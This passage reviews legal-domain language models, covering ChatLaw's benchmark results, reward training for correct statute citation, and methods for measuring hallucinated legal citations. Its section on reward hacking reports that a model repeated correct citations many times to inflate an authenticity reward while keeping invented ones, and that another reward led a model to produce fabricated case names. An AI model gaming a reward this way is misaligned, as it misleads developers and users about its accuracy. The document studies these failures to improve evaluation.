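The memorising score, which bears most directly on factual error, averages two different tasks. In one, the model recites an article of law from its number and is scored on overlap with the official wording. The other consists of multiple-choice examination questions. Fei and colleagues report that GPT-4 scored 15.38 on the first and 55.2 on the second, but Cui and colleagues print only ChatLaw's average. If ChatLaw only matched GPT-4 on the examination questions, its recitation score would be about 32.5. If it only matched GPT-4 on recitation, it would have answered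 about 72% of the questions correctly. The average doesn't show whether ChatLaw is better at quoting the law or at answering multiple-choice questions.

Some of the gain may also come from training on tasks like those in the test. ChatLaw's training data include predicting statutes, recognising names in legal texts and analysing public opinion, which all resemble LawBench tasks. LawBench takes its multiple-choice questions from JEC-QA, and the earlier version of ChatLaw was trained on examination questions. Fei and colleagues warn that models trained on these formats, or on the test items themselves, can score exceptionally high. Cui and colleagues removed duplicates from their training data but do not mention removing test questions.

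The GPT-4 scores match those Fei and colleagues published in 2023 for prompts without a worked example, so the comparison is between a 2024 model and results that were already months old. GPT-4 scored 53.85 when given one example, still well below ChatLaw.

The examination results contain a plain inconsistency. The group gives average scores of 115 for ChatLaw and 104 for GPT-4 and states that ChatLaw did better consistently. These are the yearly scores:

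| Year | ChatLaw, 2024 | GPT-4 | ChatLaw's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 113 | 102 | 11 |
| 2019 | 124 | 108 | 16 |
| 2020 | 143 | 82 | 61 |
| 2021 | 115 | 82 | 33 |
| 2022 | 78 | 118 | −40 |
| Average | 114.6 | 98.4 | 16.2 |

GPT-4's listed scores average 98.4, not the stated 104, so either the stated average or at least one yearly score is wrong. The score 82 appears twice, which looks suspicious. If one of the two should be 110, the average would be exactly 104, but that is only a guess. The mistake does not favour ChatLaw, whose average lead would be larger on the listed scores. Liu and colleagues give GPT-4 an average of 103 in their own comparison.

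The 2022 result matters more, when ChatLaw lost to GPT-4 by 40 points and scored little more than half what it had in 2020. One possible reason is that older exam papers had more time to spread through the question banks from which developers collect training data, in which case ChatLaw's lead in the first four years may partly reflect familiar questions. A hard paper is a less likely explanation, because GPT-4 had its best result that year, but five papers are too few to rule out other causes. The human examination awards 300 points for its multiple-choice part and requires 180 to pass, so if the group used the official scale, both models failed every year.

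### What the legal training and the experts added

ChatLaw's base model, InternLM2-7B, scored 43.78 on LawBench, 16.3 points below ChatLaw. Liu and colleagues put the base model's examination average at 41, against 115 for ChatLaw. Training on 4 million samples and the move from one feed-forward part to four both separate ChatLaw from its base, so these scores don't isolate the effect of either change.

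A version with the same training and no added experts would separate the effect of the experts from that of the training. The group seems to have had one, since the model-sharing site Hugging Face has a page, *ChatLaw2_plain_7B*, that lists the weights of a plain version with 7 billion parameters. Cui and colleagues give no score for it. Liu and colleagues trained a model of that size on legal data, without extra experts, and it scored 51.25 on LawBench. This suggests legal training alone can achieve a lot, although they started from a different base model, Qwen2.

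Outsiders have had trouble running the comparison. In March 2025, the Hugging Face page for the mixture-of-experts version, *ChatLaw2-MoE*, had an index of the weights but no weight files. Users had also reported there that the 2023 release was missing a configuration file.

### Whether the design reduces hallucination

Cui and colleagues state that their procedure significantly reduces errors and hallucinations. Their main reason for expecting this is that the Researcher looks up current law instead of relying on the model's weights. They do not report how many fabricated or miscited articles ChatLaw produced, with or without the agents. The LawBench and examination scores come from the model alone, so they do not measure the procedure's effect on these errors.

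The only evidence about the whole system is a set of consultations based on real cases. ChatLaw received higher overall ratings than GPT-4 and six other models, and its lead was clearest in completeness, guidance and authority. One co-author, from Peking University's law school, graded the answers. The group does not mention hiding which model had written each answer, or state whether the other models could search for law. A long report with many citations may earn high marks for completeness even if some of the citations are wrong, so measuring factual error would require checking each cited article.

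The project page has a heading, "Truthful QA Evaluation", that seems to refer to a direct test of truthfulness. Cui and colleagues give no description, dataset or score under it, and their 2024 paper does not mention such a test, so there is no published result to assess. The name resembles TruthfulQA, an English benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, but even a high score on that benchmark would reveal little about whether a model invents articles of Chinese law.

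A direct test would put the same legal questions to five systems: InternLM2, the plain legal model, the version with experts, that version with search, and the full team of agents. Lawyers would then count the fabricated and miscited articles in each set of answers. The Lawyer LLaMA paper made a similar comparison for retrieval, using only 37 questions.

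## Rewarding the model for citing the right law

In instruction tuning, a wrong digit in an article number counts no more than any other wrong token. Reward training scores whole answers, so a developer can make the score depend on whether that digit is correct.

Many legal projects use a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several of the model's answers to the same question. Dai, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LegalΔ*, write the loss for one answer o to a question q as

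L = −log p(o | q) · A

Here p is the probability that the model gives to the answer, and A, the advantage, measures how much better the answer scored than the others in its group. Suppose four answers receive rewards of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The average is 0.5, so in the simplest version the advantages are +0.5, 0, 0 and −0.5. Training makes the first answer more likely and the last less likely, and leaves the other two alone. A further term limits how far the model moves from its starting point.

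This method only partly suits law. A program can look up whether an article exists, whether its number is right and whether a quotation matches the official text. It cannot look up whether the article governs the facts or whether the argument is sound, so developers use court judgments as reference answers or ask another language model to grade the answer.

### LegalOne's five tasks

Li and colleagues gave LegalOne its reward training after continued pretraining and instruction tuning. The five tasks run from easy to hard, and the rewards become harder to verify along the way:

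| Task | Reward | Limit in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Recite an article | Overlap with the official text | 1,024 |
| Find all the articles that apply to a set of facts | F1 score | 4,096 |
| Answer a case question with 16 options | 1 if correct, otherwise 0 | 8,192 |
| Predict the court's judgment | Comparison with the real judgment by a language model | About 16,000 |
| Draft a legal document | Grade against a scoring rubric | About 32,000 |

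The recitation task uses ROUGE, a family of scores based on the words or characters that two texts share. An invented article would usually score badly, but a single wrong character barely lowers the score. In an article of 60 characters, replacing 定金 (a security deposit) with 订金 (an advance payment) leaves about 98% of the text unchanged but changes what a defaulting party owes. Requiring an exact match would catch this error, but it would also give most early attempts a score of zero, and training needs scores that differ between answers.

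In the second task, precision is the share of the model's articles that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct articles that the model found. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

In *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) describe a real case in which a man supplied petrol that his partners sold from a truck without a licence. The court cited Articles 225, 67, 72, 73 and 76 of the Criminal Law, which cover illegal business operations, voluntary surrender and suspended sentences. Qwen3-8B, a general model, cited Articles 225, 67 and 64. Two of its three articles matched the court's five, so its precision is 2/3 (0.67), its recall is 2/5 (0.4) and its F1 score is 0.5. The group's own model, trained from Qwen3-8B, cited Articles 225, 67, 72, 73 and 52. Four of its five articles matched, so its precision, recall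 and F1 score are all 0.8.

Article 52 concerns the setting of fines, and the court fined the defendant, so the extra article was legally correct. The score would have risen to 0.89 without it. This kind of reward trains a model to list the articles that courts list, even though courts sometimes leave out one that applies.

LegalOne's version also accepts inexact matches, counting an article as found when its ROUGE overlap with the correct one exceeds 0.5. This tolerates small slips in wording, but it could also accept repealed law. For example, Article 11 of the repealed Marriage Law shares most of its words with Article 1052 of the Civil Code but sets a different deadline for annulling a coerced marriage. Li and colleagues describe no separate check of the law's title or date.

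For the third task, the group generated multiple-choice questions from legal documents. With 16 options and one correct answer, a random guess succeeds about 6% of the time, compared with 25% with four options.

In the fourth task, a language model compares the prediction with the real judgment, using different instructions for civil, criminal and administrative cases. Prison terms, fines and probation periods score 1 if they fall within 10% of the court's figure and 0 otherwise. For a 36-month sentence, any whole number of months from 33 to 39 scores 1. For an eight-month sentence, as in the petrol case, only eight does. The model trained by Hu and colleagues predicted six months in that case, which they call a minor error but which would have scored 0. Its predicted fine of 20,000 yuan matched the court's exactly.

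The last task covers indictments, defence pleadings and judgments. Li and colleagues trained a separate model to supply a rubric for each type of document. They do not list the criteria, so it is unclear whether a draft loses marks for a miscited article.

### Correcting for the length of answers

Because the later tasks allow very long answers, Li and colleagues changed how the training program calculates the average reward. Suppose a correct answer has 100 tokens and a reward of 1, and a wrong one has 900 tokens and a reward of 0. The plain average is 0.5, so each token of the correct answer has an advantage of +0.5 and each token of the wrong one −0.5. These add up to +50 and −450, which means the training mostly penalises the long answer.

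The group instead weights each reward by the answer's length:

b = Σ LᵢRᵢ / Σ Lᵢ

L is the length of an answer and R its reward, so b is 100/1,000, or 0.1. The advantages become +0.9 and −0.1 per token, and the totals are +90 and −90. Li and colleagues show that this choice of b also reduces the noise in the training signal. Their proof that it adds no bias is weaker, because it treats b as independent of the answer being scored, although b is calculated partly from that answer's reward and length. Any bias should be small in a large batch. They did not test the change on its own.

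### What each stage added to LegalOne

The table shows the version with 8 billion weights, with scores in per cent:

| Training | JEC-QA | LexEval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3's own assistant | 44.61 | 60.06 |
| Legal instruction tuning alone | 52.56 | 63.68 |
| Continued pretraining, then instruction tuning | 56.37 | 68.32 |
| The same, then reward training | 62.36 | 71.19 |

The full gain of 17.75 points on JEC-QA is measured against general post-training, not the untuned base model. Reward training contributed 5.99 of those points, more than the 3.81 from adding continued pretraining.

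The 1.7-billion-weight model, which got worse with instruction tuning alone, gained only 1.46 points on JEC-QA from reward training, and the 4-billion-weight model gained 1.85. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models benefit more from reward training, but on LexEval the smallest model gained the most, 3.49 points, compared with 1.48 for the middle one and 2.87 for the largest.

Some of the improvement on JEC-QA may come from practice with the format, since the third reward task also consists of multiple-choice questions. The group did not remove the five tasks one at a time, so the contribution of reciting and finding articles is unknown.

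Reward training used only legal data, but it unexpectedly raised all nine scores on general tests (three tests for each of three model sizes). On the Chinese examination test C-Eval, the largest model's score rose from 65.0 to 70.7, which made up for what it had lost during continued pretraining. Li and colleagues attribute the gains to the logical reasoning that legal and general tasks share.

### Rewards for the reasoning

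Three projects from 2025 tried to reward the reasoning as well as the result. Dai and colleagues multiply the reward for a correct answer by a factor that grows when the model's written reasoning makes it more confident in that answer. In a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model, the F1 score for predicting articles of law rose from 77.10 to 83.14, and about half of the gain came before reward training. In the 14-billion-weight model, removing the confidence factor cut sentencing accuracy from 67.1% to 56.2% but hardly changed article prediction (85.56 to 85.09).

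*Legal Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) proposes LexPam, a method that trains a small model to calculate compensation for dismissals, work injuries and traffic accidents. Accuracy rose from 18.78% to 60.65%. Most of the reward depends on the final sum, but the model also gets a small bonus for using listed terms, such as liability and insurance, in its answer. It can therefore get the bonus by mentioning insurance without working out what the insurer owes.

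*An Explicit Syllogistic Legal Reasoning Framework for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces SyLeR, which gives the model no reward unless its answer states a rule, the facts and a conclusion. It then scores the rule by its similarity to retrieved law and the conclusion by its overlap with a reference answer. The search retrieves only one article of law per question, although many legal questions need several. If the search returns the wrong article, the model gets a higher reward for repeating it.

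### Training against invented statutes

Hu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Improving Factuality in Legal Question Answering*, tried to reduce false citations with preference training, a relative of reward training that needs no numerical score. This method takes two answers to the same question and makes the better one more likely relative to the other. The better answer came from a set whose citations the group had corrected against real statutes, and the worse one was the model's own attempt. After each round, the group dropped questions that the model now answered well and without false citations, so that training concentrated on the hard ones.

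A cited provision counted as correct only if its law title, number and content were all right. For GLM4-9B, an open general model, the share of correct provisions rose from 6.5% to 26.9% after instruction tuning and to 38.4% after three rounds of preference training. Despite this large improvement, more than three in five cited provisions were still incorrect.

The 2026 paper uses this measure as a reward. For each provision that the model cites in its reasoning, a program finds the real article closest in meaning. It then checks that the quoted content appears word for word in the official text, that the article number matches, and that the law's title is on a list of accepted names. The reward is the share of citations that pass, or zero if the answer cites nothing.

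This check would catch 订金 in place of 定金. It would still accept a genuine sentence quoted without the exception that follows it, and it would reject a correct paraphrase.

### Dropping a reward once it stops helping

Hu and colleagues (2026) trained their model in two stages. The first, JurisCoT-SFT, is a form of instruction tuning on 2.73 million questions and answers from judicial documents. DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model, wrote the reasoning that leads from each question to its answer. To filter these samples, the researchers gave the model in training each question with its reasoning and kept the sample only if the model reached the right answer within a set number of attempts.

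The reasoning averaged about 3,900 tokens and the answers about 900, so ordinary tuning would give the answers less than a fifth of the weight. JurisCoT-SFT averages the loss over the reasoning and the answer separately, then weights the two equally. On ChJGBench, a benchmark of 3,462 real Chinese cases, this raised the average score across all tasks from 0.740 to 0.767.

The second stage is reward training with LABPO. Its primary rewards, such as the F1 score for provisions, match the final tests and apply throughout. LABPO also rotates through six auxiliary rewards, which cover the answer's layout, its data format, the form of citations, a neutral style, the authenticity of the statutes, and whether those statutes support the conclusion. Programs check most of these, and Gemini 3 Pro judges the style and the support for the conclusion.

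Every 100 training steps, the researchers test the model on cases kept out of both training and final testing. If the best score has risen by less than 0.0005 over the last four tests, they drop the current auxiliary reward, return to the best saved version of the model and start the next reward. Repeating discarded steps can increase the number of training steps by as much as 80%.

The results show how much each stage contributed:

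| Test (F1 score) | Before | After instruction tuning | After reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B: cite the right provisions (ChJGBench) | 0.315 | 0.667 | 0.689 |
| Llama-3.1-8B: cite the right provisions (ChJGBench) | 0.099 | 0.414 | 0.437 |
| Qwen3-8B: name the article for a criminal case (LawBench) | 0.792 | 0.822 | 0.848 |
| Qwen3-8B: name the charge (LawBench) | 0.537 | 0.613 | 0.666 |

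Legal training more than doubled Qwen3-8B's score for citing the right provisions, but 94% of the gain came before reward training. Reward training accounted for a larger share of the gains on LawBench, about 40% on charges and nearly half on articles.

Rotating the rewards helps slightly. The average score on ChJGBench was 0.7667 with instruction tuning alone, 0.7684 with reward training on only the primary rewards, 0.7671 with all the rewards at once, and 0.7786 with LABPO, which rotates them. In a separate test without instruction tuning, changing the order of the six rewards moved the score by up to 0.0064, about half of LABPO's gain over instruction tuning alone.

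### How a model can exploit the reward

Reward training increases whatever raises the score, including behaviour that the developer never wanted. Researchers call this reward hacking. Hu and colleagues (2026) provoked it by leaving the authenticity reward on for the whole of an ordinary GRPO run:

| Model | Authenticity reward | Citations per answer | Score for the right provisions |
|---|---|---|---|
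| Instruction tuning only | 0.542 | 3.18 | 0.667 |
| Authenticity reward always on | 0.934 | 12.46 | 0.669 |
| LABPO | 0.761 | 4.27 | 0.681 |

The model had learned to repeat correct citations, mentioning each correct and relevant article 4.87 times on average, up from 1.21. Repetition raised the reward without removing errors. An answer that cites three articles, one of them invented, earns a reward of 2/3, or 0.67. If it cites one of the real articles nine more times, 11 of 12 citations pass and the reward rises to 0.92, even though the invented article is still there.

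Some of the improvement may still have been genuine. By a rough estimate from multiplying the averages in the table, failed citations per answer fell from about 1.5 to 0.8 with the reward always on, and to about 1.0 with LABPO. Counting each distinct article once would remove the incentive to repeat citations. A model could then pad its answer with other real articles, but the F1 reward would penalise any that the court had not cited.

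Rewarding a model for citing sources without checking that they are real can encourage it to invent them. *Better Call Reward* describes a model trained with this kind of reward on questions of American law.

In *Better Call Reward* (2026), the number of citation patterns per answer rose from 0.056 to 0.609. A program found 12 case names in the trained model's answers to one set of 84 questions, and all 12 had the correct form. Five were the same name, *Boxx v. Long*, which suggests a memorised pattern. Another, *Bowers v. Hardy*, resembles the real case *Bowers v. Hardwick*. Because the program keeps only one word for each party, it shortens some genuine names, so someone still has to look up each case.

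Looking up cases automatically requires a complete database. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) builds its preference pairs from a map of which Ukrainian court decisions cite which statutes, and its central point is that the coverage of such a map determines the hallucination rate researchers report. Gaps in coverage would also distort training, because a reward based on an incomplete database treats a real but missing article as invented and makes the model less likely to cite it.

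Adding repealed laws to the database fills part of the gap. But unless the program also checks dates, as a dated search index does, a repealed article would then pass the authenticity check in a case about last month's events. Neither Li and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues describe a date check in their rewards.

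## How to measure factual error in legal answers

A program that rewards a model for citing real law during training can also measure how often the model cites law that does not exist. A test needs further checks to catch errors that training did not penalise.

### Choosing the questions

A test should use questions whose answers can be checked against an official source. In the simplest questions, the model has to give the text of a provision. The *Chinese Labor Law Large Language Model Benchmark* (2026) tests 3,165 provisions this way. For example, when the model is asked for Article 16 of China's Law on Mediation and Arbitration of Labor Disputes, the expected answer is the exact official wording.

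Questions about a set of facts are closer to legal practice. For each one, a lawyer should write down in advance which articles apply and when the events took place. Some questions should also contain a false premise. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) includes a question about how the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry. The GDPR has no such requirement, so a correct answer must reject the premise.

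Published examination questions are convenient, but Han, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn in *LegalScope* that models may have seen them in training. They suggest adding questions collected after a model is finished.

The number of questions matters too. If a model makes errors on 20 of 100 questions, the 95% interval for its true error rate runs from about 12% to 28%, so another model that makes errors on 15 may be no better.

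### Splitting answers into claims

An answer can contain both true and false statements, so the tester splits it into claims that can each be judged true or false. For example, an answer stating that Article 1046 of China's Civil Code requires a man to be at least 22 and a woman at least 20 to marry makes three claims: the man's age, the woman's age and the source of the rule. Both ages are right, but the rule is in Article 1047, so one of the three claims is false, and a test that graded only the ages would miss the error.

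Language models can split answers into claims, though imperfectly. *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (2026), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, used a program based on GPT-4 to do this. The paper gives the program's accuracy as about 98%, but also reports that a legal expert accepted only 838 of the 968 extracted claims, or 87%. Neither figure covers claims that the program missed.

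### Five checks on each citation

Each citation needs five checks. The American examples below come from *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026), and the Ukrainian one comes from *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*.

| Check | Question | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Does the article or case exist? | Article 1522 of Ukraine's Civil Code, which ends at Article 1308 |
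| Number | Does the number belong to the law or case named? | *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*, 995 F.2d 348, a number that belongs to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* |
| Wording | Does the quotation match the official text? | "resides within those exclusions" instead of "falls within those carve-outs" |
| Currency | Was the provision in force on the relevant date? | China's old Marriage Law, cited for a marriage registered in 2022 |
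| Relevance | Does the source support the claim? | *Blackwell v. Eskin*, cited for a rule on defamation claims that the opinion does not discuss |

A program can make the first three checks, as in reward training, if its database is complete. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* shows how much an incomplete database can inflate the apparent rate of hallucinated citations. Four general models answered 100 questions on Ukrainian law, and a program looked up the articles they cited in a database built from court decisions. When the database held about 22,000 provisions, 15% to 21% of the citations appeared to be hallucinated. Ten weeks later it held about 317,000, and the rate for the same answers fell to between 0.1% and 1.1%.

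Only four different citations were missing from the larger database. Two were fabricated, one was a real article that no court decision in the database had cited, and one may have been a repealed provision. Official statute texts, including repealed versions, are therefore a better reference than a collection of court decisions.

Checking whether an answer uses current law requires a database of laws with their dates, like the index Fan and colleagues built for retrieval. For their recitation test, law students marked when each provision was in force across 13 amended versions of three Chinese statutes from 2000 to 2025.

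Relevance is the hardest check to automate. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a real citation makes a claim reliable only if the source supports the claim for the right jurisdiction and date.

Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, tested 14 configurations of general models as citation checkers on American court documents. When Verma replaced the cited case with an unrelated one, the models caught 93% to 100% of the errors. When only the page number was wrong, so that the citation led to another passage of the right case, they caught 37% to 61% of the errors in court opinions. They tended to accept any page on the same general subject. GPT-4o caught the most wrong pages but rejected 35% of the valid citations. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 4% of the valid citations but caught the fewest wrong pages.

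Liu and colleagues tested models with search tools as error checkers. The best, GPT-5, caught 84% of the errors the researchers had inserted into legal briefs and other texts, with an F1 score of 55%. Together, these figures imply that only about 41% of its warnings were correct. A model can help a lawyer decide which citations to read first, but the lawyer still has to read them.

### Refusals and answers without citations

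A model can avoid errors by declining to answer, so a test should report refusals separately. Suppose one model answers every question on a 100-question test and makes errors in 20 answers, while another refuses 40 questions and makes errors in 12 of the remaining 60. Both make errors in 20% of the answers they give, but the first gives 80 correct answers and the second gives 48.

Answers that cite no law also need to be counted separately. In the Ukrainian study, a retrieval system gave no checkable citation for 21 of the 100 questions, compared with six to nine for the models without retrieval. The study's formula gives a perfect score to an answer without citations, although its published averages exclude such answers.

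### The right option with the wrong article

Examination accuracy is easy to measure and compare, but it depends only on which option the model chose. For example, a question might ask for the youngest age at which a woman may marry in mainland China and offer 18, 20, 21 and 22. A model might correctly choose 20 but explain that Article 1301 of the Civil Code sets this age. It would get full marks even though it made up the article, since the Code ends at Article 1260.

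Liao (2026), in *Knowing the Form, Not the Function*, used 238 questions from Taiwan's bar examination to measure how often models give the right answer without the right citation, or the reverse. Each question had a verified record of the statutory article that governs it. The prompt required the four general models to explain their choices but did not ask them to cite statutes.

One question depended on Article 1146 of Taiwan's Civil Code. Gemma, an open model from Google, chose the right option in all five attempts. Each explanation cited three articles, but none of the 15 citations was to Article 1146. In seven of the ten possible pairs of attempts, the explanations shared no articles, which suggests guessing. Liao's count does not separate fabricated articles from real but irrelevant ones.

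On criminal law, 24% to 42% of the responses, depending on the model, chose the right option without citing the governing article. Another 15% to 22% cited that article but chose the wrong option. The first percentage is higher than the rate of wrong citations, because it includes responses that cited nothing and may include some that cited other relevant articles.

Liao then added a sentence to the civil-law prompts allowing the models to omit an article number if they were unsure of it. For three of the four models, the share of answers that named an article fell from 71–90% to about 5%. Their examination accuracy changed by less than one point, so a test of accuracy alone would have missed the change.

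Models that score well on legal examinations also tend to do well on other legal work. Han and colleagues gave 28 general models 861 examination questions and 276 tasks based on real Chinese judgments, in which the model had to argue for or against the court's view. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.82, out of a maximum of 1. But DeepSeek R1 scored 5.7 points more than DeepSeek V3.2 on the examinations and 1.5 points less on the cases, so a buyer who relied on examination scores could pick the model that does worse on cases.

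### Recitation, preference and automatic judges

Recitation tests usually measure overlap with the official text. This tests the model's memory of the law directly, but a single wrong character can change the rule while barely lowering the score, a problem that also arises in LegalOne's reward training. In a related task, *CLaw* tests whether the model can identify where a text comes from. It scores the article, paragraph and sub-paragraph separately, but gives no credit for the lower two levels if the article is wrong. Neither kind of test shows whether a model would cite the provision when it applies to the facts.

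Lawyers can also compare whole answers and say which they prefer. This works for advice that has no answer key, but it does not count errors. A grade can also fail to reflect an error. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar essay that never cited Section 1023/1, the provision that decided the case. One human examiner criticised the omission, while another examiner and two language models noticed it but accepted the reasoning.

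Answers that are more relevant to the question are not necessarily more correct. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the correlation between relevance and correctness was only 0.08.

A language model used as a judge can grade thousands of answers, and it works best when it has an official answer for comparison. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), such a judge agreed with human raters on 88% of answers, and most of its mistakes came from grading too strictly. Han and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91 between automatic and human scores on examination questions, but only 0.31 on the case tasks.

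The judge's instructions also had a large effect. Three successive versions of the scoring guide gave the same 200 case answers averages of 76.8, 56.3 and 71.3, while a lawyer's average was 75.5. The judge, a version of GPT-5.5, may also have favoured models from its own family. It gave GPT-5.5 at its high reasoning setting 92.8 on the cases, while two lawyers gave that model 77.9 on a sample of ten. These results fit the view in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) that language models alone cannot reliably grade legal reasoning.

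### Eight retrieval systems in Luxembourg

In August 2026, Das and colleagues at the University of Luxembourg published a claim-by-claim study of eight retrieval systems. Each system combined a search program, either BM25 or E5, with a general model, either GPT-4, GPT-5, Llama 3.1 8B or Mixtral 8x7B. E5 searches by meaning. Both search programs gave the model ten passages of about 600 tokens.

The study used 317 questions with reference answers, 149 on the GDPR in English and 168 on a national civil code in French. GPT-4 wrote the questions and answers, and one legal expert reviewed them.

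The study reports these error rates:

- The claim-level rate is the share of an answer's claims that neither the reference answer nor any retrieved passage supports, averaged over all answers.
- The answer-level rate is the share of answers with at least one such claim.
- The strict rates, one for claims and one for answers, count only claims that the checking program judges to contradict the evidence.

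The table gives the rates in per cent:

| System | GDPR: claim-level | GDPR: answer-level | GDPR: strict answer-level | Civil code: claim-level | Civil code: answer-level | Civil code: strict answer-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 + Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 | 29.5 | 20.8 | 17.9 | 45.8 | 24.4 |
| BM25 + Mixtral 8x7B | 3.4 | 20.1 | 20.8 | 16.4 | 41.1 | 27.9 |
| BM25 + GPT-4 | 2.9 | 30.9 | 14.7 | 4.1 | 15.5 | 20.8 |
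| BM25 + GPT-5 | 1.5 | 20.1 | 10.7 | 1.2 | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| E5 + Llama 3.1 8B | 9.5 | 48.3 | 24.1 | 11.2 | 32.1 | 27.9 |
| E5 + Mixtral 8x7B | 4.7 | 21.5 | 10.7 | 4.7 | 13.7 | 20.2 |
| E5 + GPT-4 | 3.0 | 20.1 | 11.4 | 3.3 | 9.5 | 14.8 |
| E5 + GPT-5 | 5.6 | 36.2 | 5.3 | 4.9 | 22.0 | 20.8 |

Even when few claims are false, many answers can contain an error. GPT-5 with BM25 made about 18 claims per answer on the GDPR, and 1.5% of them were false by this measure. If every claim had an independent 1.5% chance of being false, about 24% of answers would contain at least one false claim (1 − 0.985¹⁸). The observed rate was 20.1%, or 30 of 149 answers. It was probably lower because the errors clustered, with half of those 30 answers containing more than one.

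Shorter answers can lower the answer-level error rate because they contain fewer claims. Mixtral with E5 had three times the claim-level error rate of GPT-5 with BM25 on the GDPR, but it made only six claims per answer, and its answer-level rate was almost the same, at 21.5%.

The model made a large difference even with the same search program. With BM25 on the civil code, the answer-level rate was 8.3% for GPT-5 and 45.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Switching to E5 raised GPT-5's rate to 22.0% but lowered Llama's to 32.1%. On the GDPR, both models did worse with E5. A fair test of legal training should therefore give the specialised model and its base model the same search results.

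The strict rates are hard to trust. The strict rate counts only contradicted claims, which are one kind of unsupported claim, so it should never be higher than the ordinary rate, which counts all unsupported claims. It is higher in five of the 16 comparisons, including GPT-5 with BM25 on the civil code, where the strict rate is 16.6% and the ordinary rate is 8.3%. Claims may have been checked against different texts for the two rates, or the checking program may be at fault. In the earlier paper, the expert found seven contradictions among the GDPR claims. The program's precision and recall imply that it found one of the seven and wrongly flagged 37 other claims.

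The ordinary rates also treat a claim as supported if any retrieved passage supports it, even if the reference answer does not. For GPT-5 with BM25 on the GDPR, 49.6% of claims matched the reference answer, and another 48.9% had support only in the retrieved passages. Some of those are probably useful extra detail, and others may be real law wrongly applied. The 1.5% rate includes only the claims with no support in either place.

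To test whether the results held beyond the benchmark, an outside legal expert wrote 142 more questions, half on each law. The six systems that did not use Mixtral answered them. Llama with BM25 did worst on both laws, with errors in 42.3% of its answers on the GDPR and 40.8% on the civil code. GPT-5 with BM25, which had done best on the original civil-code questions, now had errors in 33.8% of its answers. GPT-4 with E5 did best on both laws, with errors in 4.2% of its answers on the GDPR and 8.5% on the civil code.

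The gap between the GPT models and Llama was roughly consistent, but the order among the GPT systems changed, although Das and colleagues describe the ranking as consistent. On the new GDPR questions, GPT-5 with BM25 made errors in 31% of its answers to false-premise questions, compared with 16% for general research questions.

The study included no specialised legal model, so it cannot show whether legal training would have lowered any of these rates.

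### Essays from the Japanese bar examination

Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, had people check the citations in much longer answers. They gave 21 essay questions from the 2021 to 2023 examinations to GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3 Opus, and told the models in each prompt to apply the law in force on the examination date. The models answered every question in three settings: with the question alone, with sample answers to other questions, and with both sample answers and the relevant statutes.

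A law school graduate then marked every mention of a law or precedent in the 189 answers. A mention counted as hallucinated if its name or number did not match a real source, or if the quoted content contradicted the source.

Of the 441 mentions of precedents, 295 (66.9%) were hallucinated, compared with 381 of the 2,575 mentions of laws (14.8%). This fits the argument about rarely repeated facts, since the main articles of a legal code probably appear in far more texts than most precedents.

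The table shows the share of hallucinated mentions, with the total number of mentions in brackets:

| Model | Question alone | With sample answers | With sample answers and statutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 34.7% (681) | 30.8% (574) | 22.8% (552) |
| GPT-4o | 11.7% (103) | 11.5% (139) | 10.2% (166) |
| Claude 3 Opus | 14.6% (144) | 17.6% (301) | 5.1% (356) |

Supplying the statutes lowered the error rate for every model, as it had in Lawyer LLaMA's smaller test. The effect was large for Claude 3 Opus and slight for GPT-4o. The researchers supplied no precedents, which may explain many of the remaining errors.

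The number of mentions matters as much as the rate of false ones. Given only the question, o3 made about 11 false mentions per essay and GPT-4o fewer than one. But GPT-4o cited little law, and legal experts gave its essays an average of 16 out of 100, against 30 for o3's. When the prompt included the statutes, GPT-4o's rate fell, but its total false mentions rose from 16 to 17 because it cited more.

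One person did all the marking, and the three models are now old. The check also did not cover relevance, so a real article applied to the wrong facts would pass. The graders' comments partly address this. Among the essays that received comments, graders noted missing or incorrect statutes in 11 of the 32 written with sample answers alone and in 6 of the 36 written with both sample answers and statutes.

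## Specialised models against general models

The error counts from Luxembourg and Japan covered only general models. Published comparisons between legal and general models mostly use benchmark scores, which measure factual error less directly. Papers reporting that a legal model "performs better" also tend to leave unclear whether it beat its own base model or the best general model at the time.

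### How LawBench tests a model

Fei, Shen and colleagues (2023) built LawBench and ran 51 models on it. Twenty were multilingual, 22 focused on Chinese, and nine were legal models, including LexiLaw, Lawyer LLaMA, and two versions each of LawGPT and ChatLaw.

The 20 tasks come mostly from public datasets and legal AI competitions. In the memorising tasks, a model recites an article of law when given its number and answers multiple-choice questions about legal knowledge. The understanding tasks include correcting errors in a sentence from a legal document and sorting marital disputes into 20 types. In the applying tasks, a model names the article or charge that fits a set of facts, predicts a prison term, adds up the value of stolen goods or answers a question from a member of the public.

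A program extracts an answer from the model's response and scores it. On a multiple-choice question, the model gets no credit if the program finds two options in the response. A model that gives correct answers in the wrong format can therefore score close to zero.

Some of the scoring is also lenient. For prison terms, the score depends on the logarithm of the gap between the predicted and actual sentences, so a rough guess still gets a high score. Baichuan-7B, a general model without instruction tuning, scored about 76 out of 100 on both prison-term tasks, but only 1.8 on the legal knowledge questions.

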